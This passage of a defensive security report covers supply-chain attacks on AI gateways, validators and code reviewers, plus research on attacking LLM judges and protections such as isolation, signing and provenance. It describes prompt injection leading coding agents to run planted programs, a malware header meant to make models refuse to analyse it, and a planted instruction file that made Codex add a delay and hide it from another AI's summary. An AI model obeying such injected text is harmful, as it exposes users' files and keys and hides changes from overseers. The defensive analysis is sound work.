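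The agent system held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. That token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had unrestricted permissions, so the attacker gained full control of every repository. Within hours at most, the attacker had used the token to steal two engineers' tokens.

A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one engineer's stolen token to start the release and another's to approve it.

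| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker switches the release process to a lookalike repository |
| 11:39 | Malicious version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Ready-to-run images of the same version appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes records of the release |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
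| 14:20 | LiteLLM's images are removed or replaced with clean ones |

Detection took 27 minutes from publication, and removal from PyPI took another 77 minutes. The images stayed available for more than two and a half hours.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official image were safe in March because that image used pinned components. In October the official image was itself malicious, and the labels for the newest and stable versions pointed to it. LiteLLM writes that its own process "built, signed and published" the release, so checking only for a signature would not have warned customers. Customers on the private enterprise version were not affected.

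### Flaws found before anyone is known to have used them

CodeRabbit is the clearest example of how much access a hosted reviewer can have. In August 2025, the security company Kudelski Security reported that its researchers had run their own code on CodeRabbit's production servers by submitting a pull request. The weak point was one of the conventional analysers that CodeRabbit ran on each change, not the language model. The analyser executed code supplied in the pull request, which let the researchers read the service's credentials, including the key CodeRabbit used to act on GitHub. That key allowed changes to the code in about a million repositories. CodeRabbit had fixed the flaw in January 2025 and said it had found no sign of malicious use.

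Guardrails AI had flaws of its own before the May attack, though the attacker did not need them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) describes a flaw in how customers install validators from Guardrails Hub. The installer ran a script named in the validator's package without checking it, so anyone who could publish a malicious validator on the Hub could run code on the computer of whoever installed it. GitLab lists this flaw for versions up to 0.6.7, as well as an older one in which a crafted file could make the framework run code when a user loaded the file.

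A validator can also expose secrets without an attack. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that some customers' validators caused it to write API keys into its logs in readable form. If a validator returned the whole request along with its verdict, LiteLLM logged all of it, including the key. Administrators with access to spending records and anyone with access to the company's monitoring data could then read the keys.

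### Friendly Fire

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published Friendly Fire, a demonstration of an attack on agents that check other people's code. They added files to a copy of a widely used open-source library and asked coding agents to test its security. Misleading text in those files led the agents to run a program the researchers had planted. In a real attack, that program could have read the user's files and keys.

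The Hacker News reports that the same files worked without changes on Anthropic's Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5. The attack works only in a mode that users must switch on, called auto-mode in Claude Code and auto-review in Codex. In these modes, a classifier allows commands it classifies as safe and refers the rest to a person. The classifier is therefore a validator, and it wrongly accepted the command.

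The agents also failed at their own task. When the researchers asked directly whether the library contained hidden instructions, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both answered no. In some runs the newer models noticed that the planted program did not match its supposed source code, and ran it anyway. The Hacker News does not give the number of runs, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. Claude Code had stopped a cruder attempt by the maintainer of another library.

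Milanov and Khlaaf informed both companies, although the work fell outside the companies' formal disclosure programmes. Neither The Hacker News nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a reply from either company. Nobody is known to have used the attack outside the demonstration.

The researchers argue that a better model cannot fix the problem, since models still confuse instructions with data. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that he agrees, but he disputes that the finding undermines the use of AI in defensive security. He blames designs in which one process reads untrusted text, runs commands and has access to secrets, with only a classifier to restrain it. Both products in the demonstration were designed this way, which supports his view, but the researchers did not test a read-only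 agent or one isolated from the user's files.

### How the cases compare

| Tool and date | Kind | Entry point | What the tool could reach | Time to detection | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March 2026 | Conventional scanner | Vendor's service account | Secrets in customers' build systems | Unclear | Stolen credentials, probably including LiteLLM's |
| KICS, March 2026 | Conventional scanner | Vendor's service account | Secrets in customers' build systems | Unclear | Altered releases, losses unclear |
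| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Gateway | Publishing token, probably stolen through Trivy | Keys for models and cloud services | At most 40 minutes to 3 hours | Malware ran on at least one user's machine |
| Guardrails AI, May 2026 | AI validator | Employee's GitHub token | Keys held by the software around it | About 2 hours | Company's deployment secrets stolen, losses among users unknown |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Gateway | Leaked key that nobody cancelled | Keys for models and cloud services | 27 minutes | Staff tokens stolen, losses among users unclear |
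| CodeRabbit, reported 2025 | AI code reviewer | Pull request that an analyser executed | About a million repositories | Found by researchers | None known |
| Friendly Fire, July 2026 | Coding agents with an AI command check | Text in the code under review | The user's computer | Demonstration only | None |

All five real compromises relied on a stolen or leaked credential or a hijacked vendor account. None began with misleading a model. In CodeRabbit and Friendly Fire, by contrast, the attack came through the material under review, which anyone who can submit code can control. Attackers may not have needed this harder method while credentials were so easy to steal, or such attacks may have gone unnoticed.

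The detection times overstate how well the vendors detected the attacks. They are measured from publication, but by then the October attacker had controlled LiteLLM's repositories for 11 days. In all three cases with a known detection time, people outside the company noticed first, either a user whose computer had frozen or researchers who monitor new packages.

### Theft and false verdicts

All the malware in these incidents stole credentials. None of the reports shows an attacker changing what a validator accepted.

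Gurucul found no changes to the Guardrails AI package outside the file with the added lines, so the package's own checks were the same as before. The second program could still have interfered with those checks, because it ran with the same permissions as the software around it. Google's entry describes theft, spreading and persistence, but no interference with verdicts.

Attackers had a practical reason to prefer theft to falsifying verdicts. They can use or sell a stolen key whoever the victim is, but a false verdict helps only someone trying to get a particular bad output past a particular company. The attacker behind a worm does not know in advance which companies it will reach.

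Stolen credentials can still be used later to give a false approval. LiteLLM's October release had the two required approvals, and the attacker supplied both with stolen tokens. Those approvals were supposed to come from people, but the same method would work on an AI reviewer whose approval counts towards a merge. An attacker with the key that Kudelski's researchers reached at CodeRabbit could have changed the code directly, without a false approval.

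A later variant of the worm did target AI analysis. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the variant's code began with text apparently meant to make a language model refuse to examine the file. Socket, the security company that found the variant, said that conventional detection methods still worked and that the trick threatened only systems that put a language model first. A refusal has the same effect as a false verdict if a company's rule set lets a file through when the validator returns no answer. Socket did not report any case of this.

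Tampering with a validator's verdicts could go unnoticed more easily than theft, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened. Researchers caught these releases because the malware contacted unfamiliar servers, carried disguised code or crashed a machine. A validator altered to wrongly approve one kind of change would not need to do any of these things.

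## Isolation and other defences against manipulation

The attackers in those incidents stole credentials that the compromised scanner, gateway or validator could reach. A company can reduce such losses by isolating its validator, which means limiting what it can read, do and reach. Isolation doesn't improve the validator's judgment, so an isolated validator can still approve a bad change. Protecting the verdict requires other defences, which have a weaker record.

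### Four limits

Anyone who writes text that a validator reads can try to mislead it, and the validator could reveal any private information it reads. A reviewer that opens linked tasks and other repositories reads text from more people, and it might repeat something private in a public comment. A reviewer of a public repository should therefore have no access to private ones.

The damage a misled validator can do depends on the tools and secrets it has. The agents in the Friendly Fire demonstration could run programs, so the researchers only had to mislead them into running the wrong one. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that a researcher obtained secrets from a vendor's own pull-request agent in its default configuration. A reviewer cannot reveal secrets it does not hold. It usually needs a key to use its language model,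 but a separate program can add that key to each request after the request leaves the reviewer.

A validator without open network access cannot send stolen data to an attacker's server or download more malware from it. The malicious Guardrails AI release depended on such a download. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, advice from the company's security testers, lists three mandatory controls for coding agents: blocking access to arbitrary sites, preventing the agent from writing files outside its working folder, and preventing it from changing configuration files, which other programs may later use without the same restrictions.

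The actions that a validator's output can trigger also need limits. A comment for a person to read triggers nothing by itself, but an approval may release new code to customers. NVIDIA does not address this problem and treats harm from manipulated output as the user's responsibility.

### An isolated review, step by step

Suppose the online shop replaces its vendor's reviewer with one that it runs itself, so that it can set all four limits.

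A small program first downloads the proposed change with a key that can only read this repository. It copies the files to a temporary machine that has no keys and runs none of the new code. It takes the review instructions from the main branch, so whoever submits the change cannot rewrite them. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) reports that the strongest attack succeeded 68.5% of the time when the attacker could alter the judge's instructions, and 53.2% when the attacker could only write the material under review. Fetching the change this way keeps the shop's keys away from hostile code, but it does not protect against malicious content in the change or against someone who can already edit the main branch.

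Next, a conventional program separates code from commentary by removing the comments from a copy of the code and leaving out the description, the linked task and any replies. The reviewer judges this copy, so a false claim in a comment cannot influence it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found in *ALIBI* that separation worked better than warnings in the prompt. An attacker can still give functions misleading names or hide a claim in the messages that the code displays. The reviewer also loses the honest comments and may reject sound code whose purpose it cannot work out. The shop could let the reviewer see the commentary afterwards, as long as this second reading can only add objections.

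The reviewer can read the copy and contact its language model, but it has no write access and can reach no other address. If it needs to run the new code, it does so on a second temporary machine, because hostile code running beside the reviewer could tamper with the verdict. The shop deletes both machines afterwards. These measures prevent a misled reviewer from changing the repository or leaving anything behind for the next review. A flaw in the software that isolates the machines could still let hostile code escape, and NVIDIA recommends giving each sandbox its own operating-system kernel to make that harder.

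The reviewer's verdict must be "approve", "reject" or "refer to a person", with a line number and a type of flaw from a set list. A conventional program discards anything else. This stops an attacker who wants the reviewer to pass instructions to the coding agent or to publish private code in a comment, but not one who only wants approval, since "approve" is a permitted answer.

Ordinary code then decides whether to merge, and it holds the only key that can do so. It checks that the approval belongs to the exact files submitted, which prevents the author from changing them after the review. It treats a missing verdict as a rejection, so an attacker gains nothing by including text that makes a model refuse to examine a file, as the Hades malware does. It can also send a change to a person after the second rejection. These checks do not help if the reviewer approves bad code or someone steals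 the merging key.

Finally, changes to payments, logins and the review system go to a person, whatever the reviewer decided. The shop lists the files involved in advance, because an attacker might mislead a model that rated the risk of each change. The list misses harmful changes to ordinary files that the payment code uses. NVIDIA warns that users who face repeated requests may approve them out of habit, which is a reason to keep the list short.

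### GitHub's design for AI workflows

GitHub has built several of these steps into GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs coding agents on a schedule or in response to events such as a new pull request. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reported in November that any customer can now use it.

According to GitHub, the agent has read-only access, no secrets, and a network connection limited to approved addresses. To post a comment or open a pull request, it must write a structured request. A separate job with its own limited permissions checks the request and carries it out if the workflow's rules allow. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes the agent as running in an untrusted context, so the design assumes someone may already have misled it.

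GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes three layers, each meant to limit the damage if the one above it fails. The top layer, planning, controls which operations the agent can request and how many, and removes secrets from its output. The configuration layer sets the firewall rules and the agent's connections to other tools. The bottom layer, the substrate, is the environment in which the agent runs. An earlier InfoQ article (2026) explains that the design keeps secrets out of that environment because an agent on a shared machine can read configuration files and the settings of running programs, where keys are often stored.

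The strength of these protections depends heavily on each customer's settings. InfoQ notes that they do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a customer can configure outputs that merge pull requests automatically, so a read-only agent can still cause bad code to merge. GitHub describes one of the checks between the agent and the repository, a threat detector, as AI-powered. The detector is therefore also an AI validator, and an attacker may be able to mislead it.

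According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, workflows triggered by pull requests ignore changes from forks by default. A fork is a copy of a project under another account, and outsiders normally use one to propose changes. The default keeps strangers' text away from the agent. An open-source project that wants an AI review of strangers' changes has to relax the default, although those may be the riskiest changes it receives.

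The design has already had one serious leak. Levi reported in *GitLost*, a post by the security company Noma Security, that an outsider could extract data from an organisation's private repositories by posting in one of its public ones. Removing an agent's write access does not prevent leaks if the agent can read too much.

### Separating trusted from untrusted text

A company that must show a model untrusted text can mark that text. Spotlighting, a method from Hines and colleagues at Microsoft (2024), alters the text throughout, for instance by replacing every space with an unusual character, so that the model can recognise it at any point. In their tests on GPT models, this reduced the success rate of prompt injection from over 50% to under 2%.

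Attackers who know about a defence can do much better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including Spotlighting, with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Marking therefore helps mainly against attacks that aren't designed to get around it, much as retraining protected Li and colleagues' judges best against the types of string they were trained on. Filters that search for injected instructions have similar limits. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, 42.1% of the strongest attacks evaded three filters combined.

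Two-model designs limit what untrusted text can affect, so they do not rely on a model to ignore instructions in that text. The programmer Simon Willison proposed one such design in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, and the privileged model refers only to the label. If a customer's email contains an instruction to delete files, the quarantined model that reads it cannot delete them.

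False data can still do harm in this pattern. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send a document to a colleague whose address is in the meeting notes. Someone who changes that address can redirect the document without giving either model an instruction. CaMeL (2025), a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, addresses this problem. Its privileged model turns the request into a short program before any model reads the notes. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the values against a policy before it uses a tool. The policy might forbid sending the document to anyone who doesn't already have access to it. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

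The protection is less useful for a validator because it covers the actions that untrusted text can trigger, not the conclusions a model draws from it. Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to stop an attack that makes an assistant summarise an email wrongly, and a validator's verdict is the same kind of conclusion. The quarantined model must read a change to judge it, and a false comment can still lead it to answer "approve". A policy could require a person's agreement before that answer merges a change to the payment files, but the shop's list of files already does this more simply.

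### Stronger reviewers and 33 missed attacks

Isolation leaves the reviewer's judgment as the main weakness. Gong and colleagues tested how much improving the review helps. Their default reviewer started a fresh, isolated session for every review and saw only the code and the public discussion. The attacker fixed whatever the reviewer objected to but kept the code exploitable. A reviewer using Sonnet 5 approved exploitable code in 33 of 159 cases (20.8%), and one using GPT-5.5 approved it in 25 (15.7%). The best attack that changed only text succeeded in 13 cases against Sonnet 5 and 2 against GPT-5.5.

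The researchers then tried five other reviewers on the 33 cases that the Sonnet 5 reviewer had wrongly approved. The attacker again had up to five rounds of review and received full explanations.

| Reviewer | Attacks caught, of 33 | Reviewer cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default, Sonnet 5 | 0 | $12 |
| Default instructions, Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Must resolve warnings from a static analyser | 20 | $50 |
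| Re-examines the whole change each round | 22 | $53 |
| Checks whether the root cause is gone | 23 | $52 |
| Runs a supplied exploit | 29 | $73 |

The table makes the default reviewer look worse than it is. It caught none of the 33 cases because the researchers chose only cases it had missed. It had resisted the attack in the other 126. The zero also comes from the original run, and the default reviewer might have caught some of the 33 on a second try, since a model's verdicts and an attacker's revisions vary between runs.

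Another experiment in the study suggests that it would. In that experiment, the attacker could reply to the default reviewer's comments as well as revise the code. The attacker succeeded in 36 cases, but only 17 of them were among the original 33. The same reviewer therefore caught 16 of the 33, even though the attacker had more options. Some of that difference may come from a change in the attacker's tactics, and other comparisons in the study showed smaller changes. Still, 16 is close to the 18 that Fable 5.1 caught, so part of the apparent benefit of the stronger reviewers may be luck.

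The selection also hides any new mistakes, because nobody ran the stronger reviewers on the other 126 cases, where they might have approved something the default reviewer rejected. If the root-cause reviewer approved none of those 126, its wrong-acceptance rate would be 10 of 159, or about 6%. If it approved 19 of them, the number of new cases the attacker won in the experiment with replies, the rate would be 18%, only slightly below the default's 21%. The ranking of the ordinary defences is also uncertain, because only five cases separate the best from the worst.

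Luck is less likely to explain the 29 attacks that the reviewer caught by running an exploit. But the researchers supplied that exploit, and a company has none for a flaw it doesn't yet know about. The result is more relevant to old flaws, for which a company can keep a working exploit and run it on every later change. Even this reviewer missed four attacks. In some, the exploit did not cover every path or type of input that an attacker could use. In another, the reviewer used a test for a different flaw instead, and in another the necessary software was unavailable.

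The defences also missed different attacks. Between them, the four ordinary defences caught 30 of the 33 attacks, while the best single one caught 23. A company that required approval from all four might therefore catch more attacks, at a combined cost of $251 for the 33 cases.

The cost figures overstate what it would cost to review ordinary changes. Reviewing stops when the reviewer approves, and the default reviewer approved these attacks after 2.3 rounds on average, or 77 reviews in total. The root-cause reviewer kept rejecting most of them and may have needed up to 128 reviews. If it did need 128, it cost about 2.6 times as much per review as the default reviewer, although its total cost was 4.3 times as high.

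To check for wrong rejections, Gong and colleagues gave all six reviewers the genuine repairs for the same 33 flaws. All 198 reviews approved the repairs, but they covered only 33 different ones. A reviewer that wrongly rejected 2% of such repairs would still have about an even chance of approving all 33. The repairs were also finished fixes that developers had already accepted, and reviewers could wrongly reject half-finished new features more often.

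The study also provides good evidence for using a reviewer that sees the code but not the description or replies that accompany it. When the attacker could revise the code, rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer, successes rose from 33 to 70 of 159, or 44%. Adding only the description gave 41 successes and adding only the replies gave 36, and neither increase was large enough to rule out chance. The combination probably worked because the attacker could make a partial repair and then explain away what remained. In one case, the reviewer did not trace the code and accepted an explanation of why a second route to the flaw was safe.

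### Explanations help attackers and honest contributors

Gong and colleagues also varied what the default reviewer told the attacker. When the attacker saw only the verdict, the attack succeeded in 19 of 159 cases. Adding the location of the problem raised this to 25, and adding an explanation raised it to 33. Each increase alone could be due to chance, but the total increase from 19 to 33 is too large for that.

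Honest contributors also need a reviewer's explanations. In SWE-Review, a study cited by Gong and colleagues, coding agents tried again after a reviewer had correctly rejected 100 of their patches. They solved the problem 8% of the time when they received only the verdict and 21% when they also received an explanation. Together, the two studies suggest that hiding explanations would cut successful attacks by about 40% and successful honest repairs by about 60%, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks. Hostile changes are rare in most companies, so the people affected would nearly all be honest contributors.

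Gong and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the reviewer gives full explanations until a security problem appears and then withholds them. This protects the information that an attacker most wants, but it also withholds help from honest authors who have made security mistakes, which are the mistakes a company most needs fixed.

Limiting the number of attempts may be better than withholding explanations. Of the 33 successful attacks, 10 succeeded in the first round and 12 in the second. If the shop had given full explanations but sent every change to a person after two rejections, the attacker would have succeeded 22 times, not many more than the 19 with five rounds and no explanations. Honest authors would still get explanations, and a person would help those who failed twice. An attacker could evade the limit by opening a new pull request or using another account, so the shop would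 have to count attempts by the code submitted as well as by the author.

### Committees of models

A company can also have several models vote on the same material. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, the strongest attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against committees of three models with mixed architectures, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. It succeeded 47.6% of the time against three models with the same architecture. They counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the outcome of a comparison, so these are not exactly wrong-acceptance rates.

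Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that committees of five to seven models reduced attack success by 47 to 55 percentage points. That reduction is measured against the weakest judge, a small Gemma model that the attack misled 73.8% of the time. The attack misled Claude-3-Opus, the most resistant of the five judges tested alone, 42.9% of the time. The committee of three was misled 39.4% of the time, which is not clearly better than Claude-3-Opus alone, given a margin of error of about 7 points on each figure. The committee of seven was clearly better, but it took about seven times as much computing as a single judge.

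The theory of independent errors gives two different predictions for these committees, depending on what counts as an error.

| Committee | Measured attack success | Prediction if each member errs 58.6% of the time | Prediction if each member errs 37.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 39.4% | 63% | 32% |
| Five models | 26.8% | 66% | 28% |
| Seven models | 19.3% | 68% | 24% |

The attack succeeded against the five judges 58.6% of the time on average. If committee members err independently more than half the time, a majority vote is wrong even more often than they are. However, the measured success rates were lower against committees. Maloyan and Namiot also report that the attack changed a judge's verdict, and not just its score, 37.5% of the time on average. Predictions from that lower rate come much closer to the measurements, so the committees' success may partly reflect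 a difference in what the researchers counted.

The committees needed 60% agreement to reach a decision, which complicates the comparison for seven models because four votes out of seven are only 57%. If the attacker needed five votes, the predictions would drop to 39% and 7%, and the measured 19.3% would fall between them. The researchers tested only five judges alone, so the committee of seven must also include other models or repeat some of those five, and the average over the five may not describe its members.

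Maloyan hypothesises that committees help because an attack tuned to one model often fails on others. Attacks developed on models that anyone can download succeeded 58.3% of the time on other such models, but only 35.2% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus. An attacker who could query the whole committee might tune an attack to all its members at once, which could weaken this protection. Researchers would need each member's verdict on the same items to measure how often members fail together, which the joint-failure formula requires.

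*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) reports much smaller gains from combining models. The researchers, from Singapore's government technology agency, tested combinations of up to four recent models on 929 messages, 159 of which were attacks. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. The best single model scored 0.880, and the best combination, a group of three, scored 0.901. Only four of the ten pairs did better than their stronger member, and all five groups of four did worse than the best group of three drawn from the same models.

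With only 159 attacks, a difference of 0.01 can result from a few messages, so the exact ranking means little. The researchers also combined the models' scores using adjustable weights, and a larger group gives this method more chances to fit random patterns in the data. Even so, the study doesn't support simply adding more judges.

Maloyan and Namiot attacked the judges themselves, and an attack that worked on one judge often failed on another. Le and colleagues instead used attacks designed to mislead chatbots, so judges erred on messages that were hard to classify, and other judges would often find the same messages hard. Extra judges are therefore likely to help most against an attack tuned to one judge, and least on messages that all of them find hard.

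## Signing rules, models and packages

The online shop's isolated review still relies on files that other people can change: the review instructions, the guard model and the packages that run them. Isolation limits the damage an altered file can do but doesn't reveal the change. A digital signature can, if the shop knows whose signature to expect and the attacker doesn't have the signer's key.

### How a company signs and checks a rule set

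Signing starts with a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash under a sound function such as SHA-256. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. For a file m with hash H(m), the signer calculates

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

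and anyone can then check that

Verify(public key, H(m), s) = true

An attacker who changes m cannot produce a matching s without the private key.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that applies written rules on behalf of other software. The shop could use it to decide whether a change merges. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes how it protects a rule set:

1. An administrator packs the rule files into one archive, called a bundle.
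2. A signing command hashes each file and lists every file name with its hash.
3. The command signs this list with the private key and adds the signed list to the bundle.
4. The administrator uploads the bundle to a web server.
5. OPA regularly asks the server for a newer bundle, every 10 to 20 seconds in the documentation's example.
6. OPA checks the signature, checks that the bundle contains exactly the listed files, and compares each file's hash with the list.

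If every check succeeds, OPA activates the new rules. Otherwise it keeps the old ones and reports the failure.

Before OPA downloads its first bundle, the administrator has to give it the public key and configure it to require signatures, through a channel separate from the server that supplies the bundles. If OPA took the key from that server, anyone who took over the server could replace both the key and the rules. OPA accepts unsigned bundles by default, so an attacker can leave the signature out unless the administrator has changed that setting. Some commands for testing rules before release don't check signatures at all.

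OPA also allows two old hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed different files with the same hash. A dishonest author could get a strict rule file signed and later swap in a lenient one with the same hash, so the shop should choose SHA-256.

An administrator who holds the private key can still loosen the rules alone. OPA currently accepts only one signature per bundle. SUSE's *Secure supply chain* describes another policy tool, Kubewarden, in which several people can sign the same policy, so a company could require two signatures.

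### Old rules with a valid signature

Suppose the administrator signed two versions of the shop's rule set. Version 40 lets changes to the payment files merge automatically, and version 41 sends them to a person. Someone who takes over the web server, but doesn't have the private key, could serve version 40 again, and its signature and hashes would still be correct. OPA's format can record a bundle's signing time, but Open Policy Agent states that verification ignores it.

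The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software updates, protects against such replays. TUF's *Security* calls them rollback attacks. It also describes a freeze attack, in which the server keeps offering files the client already has, so the client never learns of newer ones. In a mix-and-match attack, the server combines files from different versions. TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

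| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many must sign | Use of a cancelled or unauthorised key |
| Targets | The size and hash of each file | Altered files |
| Snapshot | The current version of the targets list | Mixing of versions |
| Timestamp | The newest snapshot, with an early expiry date | Withheld updates |

A client that already has version 41 rejects version 40. If the attacker hides version 42, the client detects this when the timestamp expires and no fresh one arrives. With a one-day expiry, the attacker can hide the new rules for at most a day. A newly installed client has no earlier version to compare against, so it depends on the expiry date for protection against old rules too.

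The shop must decide what to do when the timestamp expires. If its validator stops approving changes, a broken update server stops all merging. If the validator keeps approving them, an attacker who blocks updates can keep the old rules in force indefinitely. The shop could continue merging changes to style sheets and send everything else to a person.

TUF also allows for stolen keys. The root role can require several signatures, for example two out of three. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least two is

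3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. But the thefts may not be independent. At LiteLLM in October 2026, one stolen token gave the attacker the two others needed to approve a release. Keys protect each other only if a single break-in cannot reach them all.

To replace a key, the holders of the root keys sign a new list that leaves out the old key. Clients reject the old key once they have the new list, and expiry dates protect clients that never receive that list. Expiry dates also help when staff forget to cancel a credential. LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked after 136 days, but a key with a 30-day life would have stopped working on its own.

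Most of this protection takes little effort once it is running, but somebody has to keep renewing the expiring files. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these renewals the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a fairly narrow threat. That threat is more serious for a validator's rules than for most software, because an attacker may know which old rule would have let a change through.

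### Short-lived keys and public logs

Open-source projects have often managed signing keys badly. PyPI reviewed the older signatures on its packages and found many that neither it nor users could verify (PyPI, 2024). It had stopped accepting signatures of that kind in May 2023.

Sigstore, a free signing service, lets projects sign files without keeping a long-lived private key. A project's release process proves its identity to Sigstore with a short-lived token from a service such as GitHub. The process creates a new key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the public key to that identity. The process then signs the file, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key. The verifier needs Sigstore's root keys and the identity to expect, such as the release process of a particular repository. A check that accepts any valid Sigstore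 signature would accept a file that an attacker signed from their own account.

PyPI offers a similar replacement for stored publishing tokens, called Trusted Publishing, which gives the release process a short-lived credential for each upload. PyPI (2025) describes a campaign in which attackers altered projects' workflows to send stored tokens to outside servers. PyPI cancelled the affected tokens and found no sign that the attackers had used them on PyPI. Sigstore reports that projects using Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub tool also sign their releases by default.

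The public log is a transparency log, a list that the operator can add to but nobody can remove entries from unnoticed. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single top hash covers the whole list. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes, and can also prove that today's list contains all of yesterday's. Auditors compare their copies of the top hash to make sure everyone sees the same list.

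A public log prevents an attacker from signing a malicious release secretly, though it does not block the release. A project that watches the log can notice a signature its staff did not make. The attacker behind LiteLLM's October release deleted the project's own release records, but that would not have removed an entry from a public log. The log helps only if somebody checks it, and a daily check would be too slow for malware that spreads within hours.

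### Instruction files need the same protection

Rules for an AI system are often plain text, so a company may protect them less carefully than its programs. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, for example, read a project's instructions from a text file and treat them as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security testers gave Codex a simple task in a project that used a malicious library they had written. During the build, the library wrote a new instruction file. Codex followed it, adding an unwanted five-minute delay to the program and a comment meant to keep another AI system from mentioning the delay in its summary. NVIDIA presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rate.

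Codex had no internet access in the test, but it was allowed to send a pull request out of the isolated machine. The library used this route indirectly, by changing Codex's instructions.

According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little risk beyond that of a compromised library. OpenAI has a point, since a compromised library already lets the attacker run code on the machine. But a library that runs only while a program is being built or tested, and never becomes part of the product, could still harm the product if it got an agent to write harmful code into it. The same method could instruct an AI code reviewer to ignore a type of flaw.

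Hashing would catch the malicious instruction file if the shop applied it properly. The file was new, so a program that rechecked only existing files would have missed it. OPA's rule that a bundle must contain exactly the listed files would catch it. The shop should run the check after the build, on a machine the library cannot reach, and give the agent a read-only copy of the approved file. Otherwise the library could alter the checking program or change the instructions after the check.

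### Signing model weights

A downloaded guard model consists of large parameter files and smaller files, such as its configuration. Any of these files can affect its verdicts, so the signature needs to cover them all. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a process much like OPA's. A program hashes every file, writes the paths and hashes into a manifest, and signs the manifest.

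The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has turned model signing into a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced it in June 2025. According to OpenSSF, the standard works with any model format or size, and publishers can sign through Sigstore, with their own certificates or with an ordinary key pair.

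Evidence of adoption comes mainly from the organisations that developed the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF also describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Both accounts concern publishers, but a signature protects only customers who check it, and neither source reports how many do.

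A valid signature shows that the weights have not changed since the publisher signed them. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the signed weights still contain it. Someone could also alter the weights between training and signing, and OpenSSF notes that nothing on a public model site shows that an uploaded model matches what its trainers intended. A publisher can reduce that risk by signing as soon as training ends.

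The shop may also download a version that someone else has compressed to run on a smaller machine. Compression changes the parameters and therefore the hashes, so the original signature no longer applies. The shop would need a signature from whoever compressed the model, and would have to trust that person as well as the original publisher.

### What build provenance adds

A signature on a package shows who signed it, but not how they made it. A provenance attestation records the source code and build process, which helps with the problem Thompson described, where clean source code produces a corrupt program. SLSA, a framework for building software securely, defines a common format for these attestations and levels for the systems that produce them. PyPI's pages link to version 1.2 of SLSA.

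At SLSA's Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing key. SLSA (2026) reports that in the May 2026 attack on TanStack, the attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid attestations naming the correct repository and workflow. The SLSA project says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, although some reports described these attestations as Level 3. It argues that a Level 3 service would have stopped the attack, because code from one run could not have tampered with a later one.

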